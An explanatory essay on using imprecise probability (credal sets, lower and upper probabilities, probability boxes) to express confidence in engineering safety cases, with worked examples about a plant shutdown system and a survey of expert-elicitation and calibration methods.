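# Imprecise probability as a measure of confidence in safety arguments

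## Safety arguments and the uncertainty in expert judgement

Imprecise probability is a family of methods that describe uncertainty by bounds on probabilities or by sets of probability distributions, whereas the standard Bayesian approach uses a single distribution. The difference matters when deciding how far to believe a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Such arguments rest in good part on the judgement of engineers. A single probability can express how strongly engineers believe something, but it doesn't show how well founded the belief is.

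### What a safety case contains

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a British national committee on safety at work concluded in the 1970s that detailed rules had not worked. Firms complied without thinking, and the rules were often out of date before or soon after they took effect. Britain therefore made operators assess their own risks, choose their own controls and commission independent audits. Its nuclear industry still works on that principle. The "dutyholder", the organisation legally responsible for the site, writes and owns the safety case, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's notice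 *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

The argument in a case is roughly tree-shaped. The top claim is that the system is safe enough. Subclaims are the premises that support it, and they may have subclaims of their own. The branches end in assumptions or in evidence such as test reports. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds the sideclaim, a condition under which the step from premises to claim is sound. For example, if a step splits "the system is safe" into one subclaim for each hazard, the sideclaim is that the engineers have found all the hazards and have considered them in combination as well as singly. Logically, a sideclaim is just another premise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that they keep it separate because most of the remaining doubt is often about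 such conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want every step to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are. Many safety cases instead use subclaims that strongly suggest the claim without guaranteeing it. They argue that such a step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim. Their rule keeps all the uncertainty but moves it into the premises, where an assessor can at least identify it.

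### The shutdown system

Suppose, for example, that a plant has a shutdown system, software that reads sensors and stops the process when the readings leave the safe range. The top claim is that this system is safe enough. It rests on three subclaims: (A) the requirements cover every situation in which the system must act, (B) the software meets those requirements, and (C) operating conditions at the plant are as the designers assumed. The sideclaim is that nothing outside A, B and C could make the system unsafe. If the assessors accept the sideclaim, the top claim is true whenever A, B and C are all true.

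A mathematical proof illustrates the difference between A and B, which are easy to confuse. A proof can establish that a program meets its formal specification, which strongly supports B, but it cannot show that the specification itself is right, a point that Bloomfield and Rushby take from the computer scientist Cliff Jones. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work through almost this case. The claim is that a protection system's software has no faults, the evidence is a successful verification, and the assumption is that the specification captures what the engineers needed. If we suppose the worst, that the claim is false whenever the assumption is, then all the doubt about the specification carries over to the claim, however good the proof.

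So A depends largely on who did the hazard analysis, who reviewed it and what they thought to ask. C depends on operating records where they exist, and otherwise on what engineers expect.

A defeater is a reason why a claim or a step might fail. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim itself, as when an operator remembers a kind of slow leak that the requirements omit, so A is false. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, as when the test logs for B turn out to come from an earlier version of the software. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the reviewers may have found no gap in the requirements, but they all came from the team that wrote them.

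Someone must investigate each defeater that is raised, and *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes two outcomes. If the investigation sustains the defeater, the developers must change the case, and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept openly as a residual risk. If it refutes the defeater, the case stands, and the record stays in it for later readers who have the same worry. This process is meant to counter confirmation bias in people whose job is to build a case in favour of the system. Goodenough and colleagues concede that one can always think of another doubt and that at some point people decide they have dealt with enough of them, so the decision to stop is also an expert judgement.

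Testing can't replace expert judgement for the most demanding systems. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, with no other information, a run of failure-free hours gives only about an even chance that the next run of the same length will also be free of failures. Supporting the aviation figure by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, and testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century. Regulators certify aircraft anyway because they start with some confidence in how the software was made. Littlewood and Wright (2007) observe in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that much of the evidence for software in general concerns how it was built, and that experts have to turn evidence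 that it was built well into a claim about the finished product.

### A claim and the confidence in it

Engineers often state safety as a rate. For a protective system, the usual figure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails the next time it is needed. The claim "the pfd is below one in a thousand" is about the system, and it is either true or false. Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true, and doubt is one minus that. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe an argument as supporting a claim at a level of confidence. Littlewood and Wright note that one argument supports infinitely many pairs of claim and confidence, because the same evidence gives less confidence in a stricter claim.

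In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, a system passes 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the pfd were exactly 0.001, the chance of such a run would be 0.999 to the power 4,603, or about 0.01, which matches their 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. This figure assumes that the test demands are representative of real ones and statistically independent. Suppose the assessor is only 99% sure of these assumptions, and again take the worst case, in which the claim is false if the assumptions are. The doubt nearly doubles, from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199. Further testing reduces only the first term, so the doubt cannot fall below 0.01.

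Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show that a failure rate and the confidence in it interact. They imagine assessors who all think the most likely probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.003 but differ in how sure they are. They model each belief as a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail towards high failure rates. The mean of the curve is the assessor's overall probability that the system will fail on the next demand. For a fairly sure assessor the mean is 0.004, while for an unsure one, with about 67% confidence that the pfd is below 0.01, it is 0.01. Lower confidence alone therefore more than doubles the assessor's probability of failure. The result depends on the skew, which they defend partly with a small experiment in which they briefed twelve safety experts on the same system. Three experts doubted the system and gave it a very high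 failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the pfd was below 0.01, yet the pfd that resulted from their judgements was 0.01. The sample was small, but it shows that experts can disagree widely after the same briefing.

British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A study of computers in the nuclear industry, to which two of the three authors contributed, recommended a companion principle that confidence in a safety claim should be as high as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted it by 2007.

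In a 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby name two places where probabilities can enter a safety case. In an internal assessment, the top claim includes a probability, such as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), and the steps of the argument derive it from other probabilities lower down. In an external assessment, the claims are statements without probabilities, such as "the system is correct", and the assessors attach their confidence to each one from outside the argument. The argument from A, B and C calls for an external assessment because "the requirements are complete" contains no probability. If the top claim were "the pfd is below one in a thousand", the same case would also need an internal assessment.

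### Chance and lack of knowledge

The distinction between a rate and the confidence in it rests on an older one between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more or better evidence could reduce. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, illustrate the difference with a coin. The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is uncertain because of chance. If you don't know whether the coin is fair, you have a further uncertainty, which you could reduce by examining the coin.

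The distinction is less obvious for software, because a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances return. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright recall that some software experts used to conclude from this that "reliability" meant nothing for programs. It is now widely accepted that the chance comes from outside the program, because nobody knows which circumstances will make it fail or when the plant will produce them. A pfd describes that aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the pfd is below one in a thousand, or whether A, B and C are true, is epistemic. An assessor who knew for certain that the pfd was 0.001 would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, but still couldn't say whether the next demand would result in a failure.

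### Bayes' theorem and the bare number

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let E be the result that a test campaign on the shutdown software finds no failures. For subclaim B the theorem is

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / [P(E | B) × P(B) + P(E | not B) × P(not B)]

where P(B | E) means the probability of B given E. P(B) is the prior, the assessor's confidence before the tests, and P(B | E) is the posterior, the confidence after them. The other two ingredients, P(E | B) and P(E | not B), are likelihoods: how probable a clean campaign is if the software meets its requirements, and how probable if it doesn't. When the two are equal they cancel, the posterior equals the prior, and the tests have taught the assessor nothing about B. A Bayesian network applies the same rule to many uncertain things at once. It is a diagram with a node for each of them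 and an arrow wherever one bears directly on another, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that feed into it. Littlewood and Wright's network for a protective system has six nodes, among them the pfd, the correctness of the specification and the correctness of the oracle (the means of judging whether a test result is right). Their specification node feeds the oracle node, since people who misunderstood what the system should do will probably misjudge its test results too.

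Even that deliberately simplified network needs twelve numbers from the expert to give an answer in the case where everything goes well. The precise Bayesian treatment has this difficulty in general, because it requires one complete distribution for everything the assessor believes. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright doubt that experts have such a distribution in mind. An expert may be willing to say "I'm 95% sure the pfd is below this figure" and nothing more. Many distributions fit that statement, and the precise treatment requires choosing one, whereas imprecise methods use the set of all of them, called the credal set.

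Choosing a single probability to express an uncertain judgement can do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious worries about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Yet in their own method for external assessment, assessors or other specialists give each assumption a probability of being true. They acknowledge in a footnote that some of these estimates may be purely subjective while others draw on historical experience or reliability analysis, but both kinds enter the calculation as plain probabilities.

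Suppose two assessors each give a claim like C a confidence of 0.8. One has years of records from comparable plants, in which conditions matched the designers' assumptions about four times in five. The other has no records, thinks the conditions will probably be fine, and chose 0.8 because 0.9 seemed too confident. Learning of one more plant where the assumptions failed should lower the second assessor's confidence much more than the first's. A Bayesian can represent this difference with a narrow distribution over the long-run proportion for the first assessor and a broad one for the second. But the second assessor would also be guessing at the shape of that distribution, and both assessors would still enter 0.8 in the argument.

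## Representing uncertainty with lower and upper probabilities

The assessor who gave subclaim C a confidence of 0.8 without any records could have answered differently. Suppose this assessor says that the probability of C is at least 0.6 and at most 0.9, and declines to choose a number in between. The credal set then contains every probability distribution that agrees with the statement. The lower probability of C is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives to C, here 0.6, and the upper probability is the largest, here 0.9. If K stands for the credal set, then

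lower P(C) = minimum of p(C) over all p in K

upper P(C) = maximum of p(C) over all p in K

Every single distribution obeys p(not C) = 1 − p(C), so the distribution that gives the most to C gives the least to its negation. It follows that

upper P(C) = 1 − lower P(not C)

In the example, the claim that conditions at the plant match the designers' assumptions has an upper probability of 0.9, so the lower probability that they differ is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The assessor can therefore express both sides in lower probabilities, 0.6 for the claim and 0.1 against it. These add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the width of the interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) treats this remainder as the degree to which the evidence leaves a claim open. With a single distribution, the remainder is always zero, however little the assessor knows. If the credal set contains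 every possible distribution, the remainder is 1 and the interval is vacuous, running from 0 to 1.

A credal set can contain more information than the lower and upper probabilities derived from it. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of someone who makes three judgements about a football match: the home team is no more likely to win than not, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. But someone given only the intervals could combine 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which contradicts the second judgement. A bet that gains £1 on a win and loses £1 on a draw has an expected value of at least zero under the original judgements, but the expected value can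 be as low as minus one sixth of a pound under the intervals alone. Similarly, an engineer may think a gap in the requirements is more likely than a coding error without being able to put a number on either. A safety case that records only an interval for each loses this comparison.

### The weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes separated the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He thought that weight is as hard to measure as probability, and that we can only sometimes tell which of two arguments has more weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he also doubted that every probability has a numerical value,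 or even that we can always rank two probabilities.

The two assessors who both chose 0.8 for C had evidence of different weight, and a credal set can show this difference. For example, it can give the probability of heads as the single value 0.5 for a coin you know is fair, and as the whole interval from 0 to 1 for a coin you know nothing about.

An interval can be wide because evidence conflicts as well as because there is little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore objects to using the interval's width as a measure of weight, which Walley tentatively suggested in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Suppose one witness tells you that the coin favours heads, and another, equally reliable, says it favours tails. You have more evidence than before, yet your interval may still be wide. Likewise, two long and careful reviews of the shutdown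 system that reach opposite conclusions could leave an interval as wide as if there had been no review. A regulator can infer from a wide interval that the probability is unsettled, but has to look at the evidence to learn whether it is thin or contradictory.

Walley's book did much to establish the term "imprecise probability", but others had worked on the idea before him. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, starts from the use of uncertain judgements in choosing between rival policies. Elsewhere, he argues that a rational person often should not regard exactly one probability function as permissible for calculating which option has the best expected result. He contrasts this with a "black box" view, on which a person has a precise probability function in mind but can access it only imperfectly through introspection. That view is usually associated with the statistician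 I. J. Good, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he may not have held it in quite this form. Levi thinks people can know their own minds perfectly and still conclude that any particular number would be arbitrary given their evidence.

### Bets and candidate distributions

Walley defined lower and upper probabilities in terms of betting prices. For a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, the lower probability is the assessor's highest buying price and the upper probability is the lowest selling price. More precisely, Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains that the assessor will buy at any price below the lower limit and sell at any price above the upper one, and that the definition leaves open what happens exactly at the limits. An assessor with the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 would buy at 55p and sell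 at 95p, but might refuse to do either at 75p. An assessor with a single probability would accept at least one side of the bet at any price, even when they know almost nothing about the claim.

On the other main reading, exactly one distribution is right, but the assessor doesn't know which. The credal set then contains the candidates, and the assessor can safely draw a conclusion only if it holds for all of them. Miranda calls this the Bayesian sensitivity analysis interpretation, because the assessor in effect repeats a Bayesian analysis for every candidate.

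The candidate reading suits quantities such as the pfd. The shutdown system has some chance of failing on the next demand, and each value that the assessor can't exclude is a candidate for that chance. The reading suits subclaim A less well, because "The requirements cover every situation in which the system must act" is either true or false and has no long-run frequency. A "right" probability for A would have to be a number that the evidence uniquely supports, or one that the assessor holds without being able to state it, and Levi denies that there need be such a number. Walley's reading can handle A, but engineers must then imagine betting on something that may never be settled. If the plant runs for thirty years and no gap in the requirements comes to light, it is still unclear whether the bet should pay out.

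Most calculations give the same result on either reading. Walley states that lower probabilities meet his standard of consistency if and only if they are the minimum values over some non-empty set of distributions. (Strictly, he uses the greatest lower bound, since the values over an infinite set may approach a limit without reaching it.) The readings differ more over what further investigation could achieve. If one candidate distribution is right, enough investigation might identify it, whereas on Walley's reading there may be no single distribution to find.

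### Sure loss and coherence

Suppose an assessor gives claim C a lower probability of 0.6 and its negation a lower probability of 0.5. On the betting reading, the assessor is willing to pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if C is true, and up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if C is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so buying both for £1.10 guarantees a loss of 10p. Lowering each price by a penny would only reduce the guaranteed loss to 8p.

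Assigning a lower probability of 0.6 to a claim C and 0.5 to its negation is a mistake even if no one bets on C. The lower probability of 0.5 for the negation implies an upper probability of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for C. No probability distribution can give C a probability of both at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, so the credal set is empty.

Upper probabilities can cause the same trouble when they are too low. In a lecture example from NC State University (2022), someone sells $1 bets on four outcomes, one of which must occur, for 20 cents each. The seller takes in 80 cents and pays out a dollar. A hazard analysis would contain this error if it attributed every shutdown failure to one of four causes and gave each cause an upper probability of 0.2.

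Avoiding sure loss is only the minimum requirement. Suppose an assessor gives a lower probability of 0.9 to "the pfd is below 0.001" but only 0.8 to "the pfd is below 0.01". Nobody can exploit these numbers for a certain profit, but they are incoherent. The looser claim is true whenever the stricter one is, so anyone willing to pay 90p for a ticket on the stricter claim should pay at least that for a ticket on the looser one. Coherence requires each lower probability to be at least as high as the others imply, which here means raising 0.8 to 0.9. Walley's theory includes a general procedure for such corrections called natural extension, which finds the most cautious coherent bounds that still respect every lower bound the assessor stated. Miranda notes that it cannot correct judgements that lead to a sure loss, in which case the assessor has to withdraw something.

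Even so, coherence is a weak condition. Vacuous intervals for every uncertain claim are coherent, and so are narrow intervals that turn out to be badly wrong. Walley thought the condition could be considered too weak to characterise rational judgement completely. Checking coherence can help a safety case reviewer catch arithmetic and logical slips, but it doesn't show whether the numbers match the evidence.

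### A probability box for the pfd

So far the examples have mostly concerned one claim at a time. An expert on a pfd may give several points on a curve: "I'm 90% sure it is below 0.001 and 99% sure it is below 0.01." These are points on a cumulative distribution, a function F(x) that gives the probability that the pfd is no greater than x. The function can never fall as x increases, and it must reach 1 by the time x is 1. The expert's two points therefore limit it everywhere else:

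| Value of x | Lowest possible F(x) | Highest possible F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just under 0.001 | 0 | 0.90 |
| From 0.001 to just under 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| From 0.01 to just under 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

The region between the lowest and the highest curve is a probability box, or p-box, and the credal set consists of all the distributions whose curves stay inside it. The box also bounds the pfd at a given level of confidence. The pfd that the expert is 95% sure the system does not exceed must lie between 0.001 and 0.01, since every curve in the box passes 0.95 between those points.

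Risk analysts often use the slope of a p-box to represent chance variation and its breadth to represent lack of knowledge. Here both represent lack of knowledge, because the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is a fixed but unknown quantity. The slope comes from the confidence the expert stated, and the breadth from whatever the expert did not specify.

The box also limits the expected pfd, the expert's overall probability of failure on the next demand. The two statements divide the probability into three portions: 0.90 for values up to 0.001, 0.09 for values from there to 0.01, and 0.01 for values above that. To get the lowest expected pfd, we put each portion at the bottom of its range:

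0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00019

For the highest, we put each portion at the top:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0118

The upper figure is about 62 times the lower one. It is also worse than one failure in a hundred demands, although the expert is 99% sure that the pfd is better than that. Most of it comes from the last term, which assumes certain failure for the remaining 1% of probability because the expert has given no tighter limit. The next question for the expert is therefore whether the pfd could be above 0.1. If the expert could rule that out, the last term would shrink from 0.01 to 0.001 and the upper figure would fall to 0.0028.

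Experts often mean "at least 90%" and "at least 99%". In that case the lower figure falls to zero, because a distribution that assigns all probability to a perfect system also fits the statement. The upper figure stays at 0.0118, because the looser statement allows no distribution worse than the previous worst case.

A precise Bayesian might instead draw a standard curve through the two points. The log-normal curve that fits them has a mean of about 0.0007, roughly a seventeenth of the upper figure. That difference comes from how the analyst chose to shape the curve, especially beyond 0.01, and not from anything the expert supplied.

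The extreme distributions in the box are absurd as opinions, since nobody thinks that a shutdown system either fails every time or has a pfd of exactly 0.001 or 0.01. The box is therefore a poor description of the expert's whole opinion, but the analyst can improve it by asking the expert for more information. If the expert says, for example, that the distribution has a single peak, the analyst can remove every distribution that doesn't, and the bounds may tighten. Until then, the analyst keeps the extreme distributions to avoid assuming opinions the expert hasn't stated.

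### A distribution over probabilities

Instead of using a credal set, a precise Bayesian can represent uncertainty about the right probability with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. In the last section, a Bayesian could use this to distinguish the assessor with records from the one without.

Suppose that comparable plants all have the same unknown chance t of meeting the designers' assumptions, and that the plants are independent of one another once t is known. An assessor knows only that t lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The Bayesian might spread probability evenly over this range. The probability that the next plant meets the assumptions is then the average of t, which is 0.5. The probability that the next two both do is the average of t squared:

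(0.8³ − 0.2³) / (3 × 0.6) = 0.504 / 1.8 = 0.28

A credal set that contains every value of t in the range, without weights, gives corresponding answers of 0.2 to 0.8 for one plant and 0.04 to 0.64 for two.

The figure of 0.28 is higher than the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that would result from a chance known to be exactly 0.5. The extra 0.03 arises because a success at the first plant is a reason to think that t is high. If the distribution over t were narrower, one success would change the estimate of t less. Philosophers call this stability "resilience", and it is the standard Bayesian answer to Keynes's point about weight. Precise Bayesians can therefore represent weight, but it is lost if only the average of the distribution enters the safety argument.

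The choice of an even distribution needs a justification, because other choices can give very different results. Consider three second-order distributions: one puts all its weight on 0.5, one spreads it evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and one puts half on 0.2 and half on 0.8. All three give a probability of 0.5 that the next plant succeeds, but for ten successes in a row they give about 0.001, 0.013 and 0.054. The shape of the distribution has a large effect on long runs, which safety claims are often about, and little or no effect on short ones.

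An "even" distribution also depends on the scale used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Chandler that if you suspend judgement about a quantity, you should also suspend judgement about its inverse, yet an even distribution over one is uneven over the other. If a pfd lies between 0.001 and 0.01 and we spread probability evenly over that range, there is a 50% chance that it exceeds 0.0055. But we could equally describe the system by its average number of demands per failure, which lies between 100 and 1,000. If we spread probability evenly over that range instead, the chance that the pfd exceeds 0.0055 is only about 9%. An assessor who claims to be neutral has to justify the choice of scale. A credal set containing every distribution over the range avoids this choice because it is the same on both scales.

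Bayesians have several replies. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey was content to use an even distribution as a precise description of his uncertainty, though he recognised that critics would see the precision as unjustified. Jon Williamson argues that the language in which we describe a problem encodes some of our evidence, so the choice of scale need not be arbitrary. This argument has some force in engineering, where there can be physical reasons to prefer one scale. Others, following William James, hold that we may believe what we like as long as it is consistent with the evidence. That view is much less useful in a safety argument, because even if an assessor may be free to adopt an even distribution, a regulator who has to rely on the result needs a reason to adopt it too.

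In practice, a careful Bayesian would try several second-order distributions and see how much the answer changes. This is close to using a credal set on the candidate reading, but with only a few of the candidates. The results are easier to compute and probably more realistic, but they may miss the worst case.

The precise approach has a clear advantage for checking forecasts against outcomes. Single probabilities can be scored with strictly proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score only if they report exactly what they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule giving a single numerical score can do this for imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious failing, and cites later work on weaker conditions that an imprecise score can meet.

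### Are the endpoints arbitrary?

The endpoints of an interval also need justification. An assessor who says "0.6 to 0.9" has named two exact numbers, and may have no better reason for 0.6 than for 0.61. If the evidence is too weak to support one exact probability, it is unclear how it could support two exact endpoints. Replacing the set of probabilities with a set of such sets would again require exact boundaries. Williamson calls this regress the "uncertainty escalator" and argues for stopping at a single probability.

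Second-order distributions have the same problem. The uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.8 has the same two endpoints as the interval, plus an exact density at every point between them. An assessor who is unsure of that distribution could add a third-order one, and so on. Every approach has to stop somewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests stopping where the model is good enough for its purpose. Someone calculating tides, for example, has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. On this view, credal sets are worth their extra complexity if they record something important that a single number leaves out.

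Walley's reading gives a more specific defence, because it does not require the interval to describe everything someone believes. A lower probability of 0.6 commits the assessor to buying the ticket below 60p, but leaves open whether a little more thought would justify 62p. An unsure assessor can therefore make a weaker commitment by lowering the endpoint to 0.55. A single probability cannot be weakened in this way, because lowering the probability of a claim from 0.8 to 0.7 also raises the probability of its negation from 0.2 to 0.3, which is a new assertion that needs its own support. However, this caution has no natural limit, and an assessor who keeps widening the interval will end up with a vacuous one.

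Another way to make the set's boundary less sharp is to grade the distributions inside it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that each distribution should have a degree of reliability, and that decision-makers should consider only those above a threshold suited to the occasion. They compare a tennis match between two players you have never heard of with one where you know that one player is far better, but not which one. An interval for the first server's chance of winning would be very wide in both cases. Reliability distinguishes them, because it is spread over the whole range in the first match, but is high near 0 and near 1 and lower in the middle in the second. However, this approach requires a reliability ranking and a threshold, and someone has to justify both. Lyon (2017) also treats imprecise probabilities as a model of vague belief, and adds a best guess to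 the usual set.

For a safety case, the most practical test is to move the endpoints and see whether the decision changes. If the system would be acceptable with a lower probability anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, it doesn't matter that 0.6 was a round number. But if the standard for acceptance is 0.6, the decision depends on a digit that the assessor may have chosen with little thought, and none of these replies removes that difficulty.

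## Obtaining and combining experts' intervals

An engineer asked for a range may give one for a physical quantity or for a probability, and the two lead to different credal sets. Suppose an analyst asks how many demands the shutdown system will face in a year, and the engineer answers, "Between 2 and 10, and I'm 90% sure." This is a range for a quantity at a stated confidence, and its credal set contains every distribution that puts 0.9 of its probability between 2 and 10. The engineer hasn't said how the remaining 0.1 is split between values below 2 and values above 10, so the probability of more than 10 demands could be anything from 0 to 0.1. If the engineer had instead given 2 and 10 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, that probability would be exactly 0.05. In both cases, the expected number of demands has no upper bound, because the engineer has set no limit on how far above 10 the number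 might go.

An expert who says "The probability of C is between 0.6 and 0.9" is giving a range for a probability, which corresponds to the credal set described in the last section and has no confidence level. An analyst who then asks "How sure are you of that range?" is asking a different question. An answer of 80% implies a 20% chance that the right probability lies outside the range, which makes the interval part of an incomplete second-order distribution.

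An expert may also make a partial statement, such as "I'm 90% sure the pfd is below 0.001". The credal set is then a probability box like the earlier one, but with only one fixed point.

Most tests of expert judgement use ranges for quantities, because nobody can directly observe a pfd or any other probability. If an expert predicts between 2 and 10 demands in a year, for example, anyone can check the prediction at the end of the year.

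### Structured elicitation

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Researchers have also begun to run the method with language models in place of people. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* used a Delphi process with a four-step question meant to limit overconfidence. Each expert gave a minimum, a most likely value, and a maximum for quantities such as the number of dogs per boat, along with their confidence that the range contained the true value.

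The analysts then converted all the ranges to 80% confidence. If they scale proportionally and an expert says "2 to 10, most likely 5, and I'm 60% sure", they multiply the distance from 5 to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives about 1 to 11.7. This makes the answers comparable, but it assumes that the expert's uncertainty keeps spreading at the same rate outside the stated range. It can also give an impossible value, such as a minimum of −1 dogs if the same expert had been only 40% sure.

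In the Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, the experts meet as a group. They first agree on a precise definition of the quantity, and then each privately writes down a few points of their probability distribution for it. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's points, shows all the curves to the group and leads a discussion of why they differ. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The result is one precise distribution. An analyst who wants bounds can keep the points the group agreed on and skip the final curve, since the experts never chose its shape in any detail.

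Roger Cooke's classical model combines experts' estimates without requiring them to agree. It weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator based the seed questions on past price changes because the target questions were about future ones. The experts discussed the wording together and revised several of the target questions. Each then gave their estimates to the facilitator in confidence.

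Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. For each seed question, an expert usually names three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. These values create four bins, which should catch the truth with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If N is the number of seed questions, s the share of true answers that fell in a bin and p the share that should have, the analyst calculates

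T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

An expert's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as theirs, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a T of about 1.8 and a score of about 0.62, while an expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a T of about 12.4 and a score of about 0.006. The first expert's score is about a hundred times higher, although their 90% ranges contained only four more of the 20 answers (16 rather than 12).

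A second score measures how narrow an expert's distributions are, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, drops experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, and averages the distributions of the rest. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives this average the best combined score on the seed questions.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, averaging their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 46%. Using performance weights instead improved them by 65%, so most of the gain came from using the whole distributions. These results are for single best guesses, whereas a safety case depends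 more on the tails.

Critics cited by Calleo object that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule and that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions. Calleo adds that the score assumes the seed questions are independent, although their answers often share a cause. One unexpected event can then push many answers into the same bin and make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. In simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. For three social science studies, Calleo estimates that sets of 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Seed questions taken from one plant's maintenance records would probably have the same problem, since a single bad batch of valves could affect half the answers.

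Good seed questions are also hard to find for some claims in safety cases. An analyst can test a maintenance engineer on last year's repair times or false alarms. It's much harder to test someone's judgement that a set of requirements is complete, because there are few other sets whose completeness anyone knows.

### How often the ranges contain the truth

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. In *Managerial miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The actual return was inside the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. If the errors followed a normal curve centred on the forecasts, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the returns.

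Knowing the subject helps, but experts' ranges still miss the true value too often. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople gave 75% ranges for four outcomes of the COVID-19 pandemic. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.82 and the laypeople's 0.49.

Regular feedback does not seem to be enough to prevent overconfidence. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (Irish Times, 2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts from an economic survey. The forecasters received regular feedback, but they were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (Axios, 2024) reports that the economist Marco Del Negro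 analyzed the same survey and found that the forecasters did fairly well in the near term but were overconfident about the next year or two, a much shorter period than the decades that safety claims often cover.

These studies provide less evidence than their sample sizes suggest. All the executives who answered at the same time were forecasting the same market, and the 93 pandemic experts all faced the same four outcomes, so one surprise could make nearly everyone wrong at once. None of the studies tested safety engineers. I still expect engineers to have similar trouble with very small failure rates, because someone who judges that a pfd is 0.001 may never see a failure that shows they were wrong.

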